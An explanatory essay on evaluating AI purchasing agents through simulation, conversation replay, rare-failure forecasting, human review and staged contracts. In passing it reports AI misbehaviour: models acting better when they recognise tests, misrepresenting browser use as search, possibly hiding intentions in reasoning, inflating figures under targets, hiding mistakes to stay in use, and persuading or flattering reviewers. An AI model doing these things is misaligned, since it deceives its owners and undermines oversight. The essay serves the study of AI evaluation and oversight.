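In a simulated test, a second AI model usually plays the other party, and software returns invented results when the agent looks something up or places an order. A bad contract costs nothing, and with a thousand negotiations per version, luck hardly affects the comparison. But the extra runs only measure more precisely how each version does with the simulated supplier, and the manufacturer needs to know how it would do with the real one.

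The digital bank Nubank has checked how well such tests predict real results. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated and real conversations for four versions of a customer-service agent that the bank had already deployed. The simulation ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two. Simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.74, but with only four versions, unrelated scores would have a correlation at least that high about one time in eight. A cruder simulator ranked the best version last.

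Nubank then used simulation to develop a successor. In a live A/B test, the share of sessions in which customers settled their problem without asking for a human was 4.9 percentage points higher with the new agent than with the old one. The bank also needed 4.4 days per version instead of 21.2. It uses simulation to choose which candidates to test live, and the live test to decide what to launch. The manufacturer can also screen candidates in simulation, but it has no live test for its controllers.

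Simulated customers are often easier to deal with than real ones. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people bring 165 customer-service tasks to an agent, then gave the same tasks to 31 AI models playing customers. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with the models, which tended to be polite, supply the details at once and put up with mistakes.

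This matters because easy customers don't help every version equally. A version that is good with vague or angry people loses that advantage when there are no such customers.

The choice of simulator matters too. In Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), *Lost in Simulation*, the same agent's success rate moved by almost 9 percentage points when the researchers changed only the model that played the customer. The manufacturer was hoping to detect a gain of 5. Simulation also made the hardest tasks look harder than they were. Agents succeeded on 30.8% of them with US participants, although they had failed every simulated attempt. (Part of that gap is probably selection, since the researchers defined the hardest tasks as those on which five simulated attempts had all failed.)

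Researchers have also built simulations of longer jobs. In Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year and negotiates with suppliers who may act in bad faith. Andon Labs, which developed the benchmark, also helped Anthropic put an agent in charge of a real shop in its office. The agent lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. In PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs said the agent had done better in simulation mainly because human customers are unpredictable.

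A more realistic simulation might have included such customers, but it would have been harder to score. *Business Arena* (2026) describes this as the central tension in simulating businesses, because real markets have hidden information and no single right course of action, and simplifying them removes much of what makes business difficult.

### Two layers of assumptions

Even a good simulated supplier only shows what terms the agent would get. The manufacturer also has to know how those terms would turn out over three years.

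In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) treat simulated responses as proxies for human ones and correct them with human data. Their method relies on the same assumptions as a surrogate index.

The researchers tried the method on 417 old headline tests from the website Upworthy, in which one of two headlines was a question. Human readers clicked on the questions less often. An AI model that predicted the click rates got the direction right but predicted an effect only 39% as large. After they corrected its predictions using human data, the best estimates were close enough to the real effect that chance could explain the difference.

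For long-run effects, the analyst needs two such corrections, one from simulated to human responses and one from early human responses to the later outcome. In the simplest case, the corrections multiply:

$$\text{long-run effect} = \gamma \times c \times \text{simulated effect}.$$

$c$ converts a simulated response into a human one, and $\gamma$ converts the early human response into the later outcome. If each could be wrong by a third in either direction, the estimate could be from 44% to 178% of the true effect. If either has the wrong sign, the manufacturer will choose the worse version.

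Persson and colleagues conclude that the design of an A/B test on people makes it correct, whereas a test on simulated people depends on assumptions, which are hardest to justify where simulation could help most. For boxes, the manufacturer could check $c$ against dozens of real negotiations. For the controllers, it would have to assume that two powerful suppliers resemble the firms that sell it boxes, or rely on an AI model's prediction of how they bargain.

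### Replaying real conversations

An owner can test an agent on messages real people wrote, which avoids having to invent the other party. OpenAI takes old conversations, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has a new model write the next reply. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used this method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) to predict how often new versions of GPT-5 would misbehave in ChatGPT, then compared the predictions with what happened after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

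When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's older tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts, cover only disallowed content, such as sexual material. On those kinds of misbehaviour, replay was right 92% of the time and the older tests 54%.

Predicted frequencies were mostly within a factor of two to five of the real ones, but the worst miss for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that it would misbehave as often as the previous model. That baseline is useful because many updates change little, and a forecast is worth making only when something does change.

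Models are also less likely to recognise replayed conversations as tests than invented cases. This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to tell tests from real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of the older test runs as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

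Replaying an agent's work is harder, since its actions depend on files and databases that have changed in the meantime. Letting an unreleased agent act on the live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had another model imitate the systems' responses in about 120,000 coding sessions. It gave this model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, records of past responses and read-only access to network services. The imitation was then good enough that a model trying to pick out the real session did no better than chance.

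The manufacturer could replay its 120 old negotiations to see what a new version of the agent would write next. If the new version offers to waive penalties in thirty of them, the manufacturer has good reason not to launch it. But the replay can't show how the supplier would react, so the manufacturer learns what the agent would do but not how the negotiation would end.

### Failures that no test has produced

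Replay can also miss rare disasters. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear among one million replayed ones. By the rule of three, if a test of 1,000 cases finds no failures, a failure rate of up to 0.3% is still plausible. At that rate, a busy agent would fail regularly.

The rule of three is so pessimistic because it uses only one fact about each case, which is that nothing went wrong. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each one. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a query that produces a safe answer today may produce a dangerous one tomorrow. Jones and colleagues estimate how *likely* each test query is to produce the dangerous behaviour, even if it hasn't yet done so. Their method works as follows:

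1. Estimate this probability, $p$, for every query in the test. The tester can read off the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer, or ask the same query many times and count.
2. Convert each probability into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which is higher for riskier queries.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit the line $\log(1/n) = a\psi_n + b$, where $\psi_n$ is the score that one query in $n$ exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, gives reasons to expect a straight line for the riskiest queries.
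4. Extend the line to the number of queries that the model will receive after launch.

Suppose that the riskiest query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000. On the fitted line, $-\log p$ then shrinks by a third each time the number of queries grows tenfold:

| Number of queries | Chance of failure for the riskiest one |
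|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (tested) | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 6.5% |

If the model answered each of the 1,000 test queries once, the chance of seeing a failure would be only about 0.01%. Across a million queries after launch, the chance of at least one failure would be about 70%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on making dangerous substances and on multiple-choice questions that gave models a chance to seek power or avoid a shutdown. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, their forecasts for dangerous substances were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. The forecasts of the riskiest query's probability were too low about a third of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of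 the ten riskiest.

The forecasts were tested across at most three orders of magnitude. A developer with billions of queries would have to extrapolate further from only ten points.

The method also assumes that future queries resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the queries differ. They acknowledge that attackers adapt and people find new uses for better models. They suggest repeating the forecast on live queries after launch, so that a developer can update it as use changes and see whether the model is getting closer to a failure.

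For a purchasing agent, each "query" is a negotiation that may take hundreds of steps. To find out by repetition that an agent has a one-in-10,000 chance of accepting a ruinous clause, the developer would have to rerun that negotiation tens of thousands of times. Repeating a single step, such as the moment when a supplier proposes the clause, would take less computation. Either way, the forecast covers only the agent's behaviour, not outside events such as a supplier's bankruptcy.

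A forecast that is accurate to within a factor of ten is good enough for a warning. If a developer expects between one and ten disasters a month, it should fix the agent before launch. But the manufacturer wanted to know whether a new version would ruin one contract in 1,000 or two in 1,000, and these forecasts are far too rough for that.

### Judging a contract on the day of signing

The manufacturer could also ask whether signing a contract was sensible, given what anyone could have known that day. This avoids the three-year wait and removes the luck that makes outcomes noisy.

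Suppose one controller firm asks $4.8 million and has a 2% chance of a failure that would cost the manufacturer $5 million. The other asks $5 million and has a 1% chance of the same failure. The expected costs are $4.9 million and $5.05 million, so the agent is right to choose the first. If that firm fails, the choice will look like a blunder, and an owner who judges by outcomes might retrain the agent to avoid a good bet.

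People can review every decision when decisions are rare, even though that rarity makes A/B tests hard. If a lawyer and a buyer each spend a day on every contract, the manufacturer uses 80 working days a year. A platform could not review billions of ranking decisions this way.

Review also gives the owner a way to control the agent's decisions, since a reviewer can stop a contract before it binds anyone. OpenAI took a step toward this kind of review when it accepted testers' unease as a reason to block a launch.

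But reviewers can be wrong about the facts a decision depends on. If the first firm's real chance of failure is 6%, its expected cost is $5.1 million and the agent should have chosen the other firm. Neither the agent nor the lawyer has seen enough failures of controller firms to tell 2% from 6%. When an agent becomes better than its reviewers at judging such facts, the reviewers may also start to reject good decisions because they don't understand them.

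Reviewers may also reward persuasive reasons. An agent that writes a confident, well-organised case for a bad supplier could get a better score than one that admits its doubts about a good supplier. If the manufacturer keeps whichever version gets the most approvals, it may select for persuasion, much as ChatGPT's user ratings selected for flattery. Even the professional analysts in Anthropic's trial, who were experts in their own field, went along with 86% of the agent's choices.

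AI reviewers can read far more than people can, but they have their own biases. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 gave higher ratings than people did for how natural a conversation felt and for willingness to use the agent again, but was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task. Owners should probably rely on AI reviewers more for checking facts than for overall impressions.

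The stated reasons may also differ from the real ones. Williams and colleagues write that detecting deception often depends on a model's written reasoning revealing what it intends. They think it generally does today, but that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions.

An owner can at least measure how well its reviewers catch flaws. The manufacturer could plant a harmful clause in each of 30 draft contracts and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 24, their true detection rate is probably between 60% and 90%. This takes a few weeks instead of decades, because the manufacturer can make as many flawed drafts as it needs. The test doesn't measure how well reviewers catch flaws that nobody thought to plant, which probably include ones that the agent understands and the lawyers don't. The manufacturer could also have reviewers read the contract before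 they see the agent's summary of it.

### Learning from one bad contract

Organisations had to learn from rare events long before they used AI. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two ways to do this. An organisation can experience the event more richly by examining many aspects of it from several points of view. It can also simulate experience by studying events that nearly happened or imagining how things might have gone differently.

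Suppose a shipment of controllers comes three weeks late, when the pump factory has two days of stock left. An outcome score would record only that the shipment was late. A rich description would draw on the agent's transcript, the shipping records, and accounts from the supplier and the buyer who placed the order. These might show that the agent gave up a penalty clause in return for a discount, that the supplier then served a customer whose contract had one, and that the buyer noticed the delay but assumed the agent was handling it.

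The factory never closed, so this was a near miss. *Categorizing errors in high‐reliability organizations*, which covers industries such as nuclear energy and aviation, describes near misses as early warnings that let an organisation fix a weakness cheaply. They are also more common than disasters, so there are more to study. But a manager could equally conclude from this one that the stock was large enough and the system worked.

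People tend to find near misses reassuring. Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) reports on Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley's study of airline data from 1990 to 2007. Airlines learned from a near miss if it belonged to a recognised category and they knew that the category had caused accidents before. By the same logic, an agent's owner is most likely to ignore a new kind of mistake, and agents may well make mistakes that no human buyer has made.

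Owners can also draw the wrong lesson from a single case. After the late shipment, the manufacturer might order its agent never to give up a penalty clause. If the supplier was late because of a fire, that rule would have made no difference, and the manufacturer might lose a good supplier by insisting on it next time. March and colleagues point out that an organisation has to balance agreeing on an interpretation with getting it right. Everyone may accept a confident report that doesn't identify the cause.

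With an agent, the owner can test some of the imagined alternatives. Suppose the manufacturer has saved all the input the agent had when it gave up the clause. The manufacturer can then rerun the agent from that point 100 times. If the agent gives up the clause in 70 runs, the mistake was a habit, but if it does so in only two, the manufacturer was mostly unlucky. The manufacturer can also remove the supplier's offer of a discount, or change the agent's instructions, and see whether the agent gives up the clause less often.

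These reruns turn one case into a fairly large sample, on which the manufacturer can run a randomised experiment. They can show why the agent acted as it did and whether a correction works, so the manufacturer can use the lesson to steer the agent and not just as a warning. The manufacturer still won't know whether the clause would have made the shipment arrive on time, because nobody can rerun what the supplier did. Reruns also require a copy of the same version of the agent and of the data it saw. Datadog found that it could not replay old investigations once their data had expired.

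### Smaller commitments

An owner can make a large decision smaller instead of judging it better. The manufacturer could sign with a controller firm for six months, with the right to extend for another two and a half years at an agreed price. It could also give a fifth of the order to the other firm, or insist on a right to cancel.

Suppliers charge for such flexibility. Let $q$ be the chance that the contract is a bad one, $d$ the chance that the problem shows during the first stage, and $S$ the loss that the manufacturer avoids by leaving at that point. Staging is worthwhile if

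$$q \times d \times S > \text{the extra cost}.$$

Suppose a bad three-year contract would cost the manufacturer $2 million, spread evenly over the term. Leaving after six months avoids five-sixths of that, or about $1.67 million. If one contract in ten is bad and the first six months always reveal it, staging saves $167,000 on average. If the supplier charges 3% more for staging a $5 million contract, that adds $150,000, so staging is just worth it. If the first six months reveal a bad contract only half the time, staging saves $83,000 on average, which is less than the extra charge, and the manufacturer should sign for the full three years.

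Staging works best when problems show up early. The first deliveries will expose a careless box supplier, but a controller firm can perform perfectly for six months and go bankrupt in the third year. A short first stage may also cause some of the problems it is meant to prevent, because a supplier with a six-month order has less reason to reserve capacity or invest in new equipment.

Persson and colleagues describe a similar trade-off for companies that rely on simulated users. These companies can also run a pilot with human users, which becomes an ordinary A/B test if it is large enough. The pilot costs money and exposes some people to a possibly worse product, but it lowers the chance of launching the wrong version to everyone.

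Shorter contracts could also make A/B tests more practical. If 120 contracts each came up for renewal every six months, the agent would make 240 decisions a year instead of 40. The test for an improvement from 80% to 85% would then take about eight years of signing instead of 46. It would actually take longer, because successive contracts with the same supplier tend to succeed or fail together. Staff and suppliers would spend far more time negotiating.

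Some decisions can't be split into stages. A company can't buy a sixth of its competitor's factory for a trial period, and it may lose the deal if it asks for more time. Rivals willing to commit at once can offer better prices and move sooner. An owner who hired an agent for its speed gives up some of that speed by staging decisions.

### How boards steer executives

Boards of directors can't A/B test chief executives either. In five years, an executive may make only a few decisions that determine how the company does, and the results also depend on the business cycle, the work of predecessors and luck. Boards still have some control, mostly over the person rather than the decision. They choose who gets the job, say what the executive may do without asking, tie pay to results, and dismiss executives who do badly. The manufacturer can try all four with an agent.

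**Selection.** An owner choosing an AI agent can put every candidate through the same trial, whereas a board choosing a chief executive has to judge candidates by their records at other companies, which are short and ambiguous. *CEO-Bench* (2026) has agents run a simulated startup for 500 days, handling prices, marketing and budgets. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models a simulated year in which they chose contracts, some with clients acting in bad faith, and ran each model three times. An owner could run each candidate 300 times but would still be selecting for success in the simulation.

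An executive's record also comes from the same person who will do the job. But a developer may update an agent every two months, so a good record from the spring is weaker evidence about the version in use in the autumn.

**Mandates.** An owner can have more control over an AI agent's mandate than a board has over a chief executive's. A chief executive who exceeds her authority may face consequences afterwards, while a company can build its signing software to reject any contract above $100,000 that no manager has approved. Broad goals are harder to enforce. In the second phase of Anthropic's shop experiment, an AI "CEO" set business goals for the shopkeeper and approved strategy. The Decoder reports that discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but that the overall results were mixed.

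**Incentives.** A bonus can influence an executive before she receives one, because she can read her contract and wants the money. An agent has no use for a salary. The nearest equivalent is its training reward, which usually requires many scored attempts and so faces the same shortage of cases as an A/B test. An owner can tell an agent its targets, but targets have drawbacks for people and possibly for agents. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) notes that performance targets are a common cause of accounting fraud in human firms, so its simulated coffee trade includes a test of whether agents under such pressure inflate their figures.

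**Dismissal.** An owner can replace an agent in minutes, without severance pay. Dismissal also works as a threat to executives, who care about their careers, reputations and legal liability, but owners can't count on an agent having such concerns. An agent that did want to stay in use would have a motive to hide its mistakes. A replacement may also share the old agent's faults if both run on the same underlying model.

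Boards often do badly with these tools, and some learn that an acquisition was a disaster only years after approving it. Still, their example shows that companies can operate, and sometimes prosper, without the kind of control a platform has over its feed. It is weaker evidence that the same tools will be enough for agents, because boards also rely on a lifetime's knowledge of how people behave.

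The owner has one big advantage over a board, because it can give the same case to two versions of an agent. Suppose both versions draft terms for every contract, and reviewers estimate each draft's final cost without knowing which version wrote it. Across contracts, the estimates differ from the forecast with a standard deviation of 30%, mostly because some contracts are harder than others. Comparing two drafts for the same contract cancels out that difficulty, so the difference between their estimates might have a standard deviation of only 10%.

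To detect a saving of 5%, separate groups would need 576 contracts per version. With paired drafts, the number is

$$n \approx \frac{8 \times 10^2}{5^2} = 32,$$

which the manufacturer has in less than a year. (The 16 in the usual formula becomes 8 because the test estimates one average difference instead of two separate averages.) The test depends on the reviewers' estimates, so it would favour whichever version is better at impressing them. It also covers only the opening terms, because the real supplier will negotiate with just one of the two versions.
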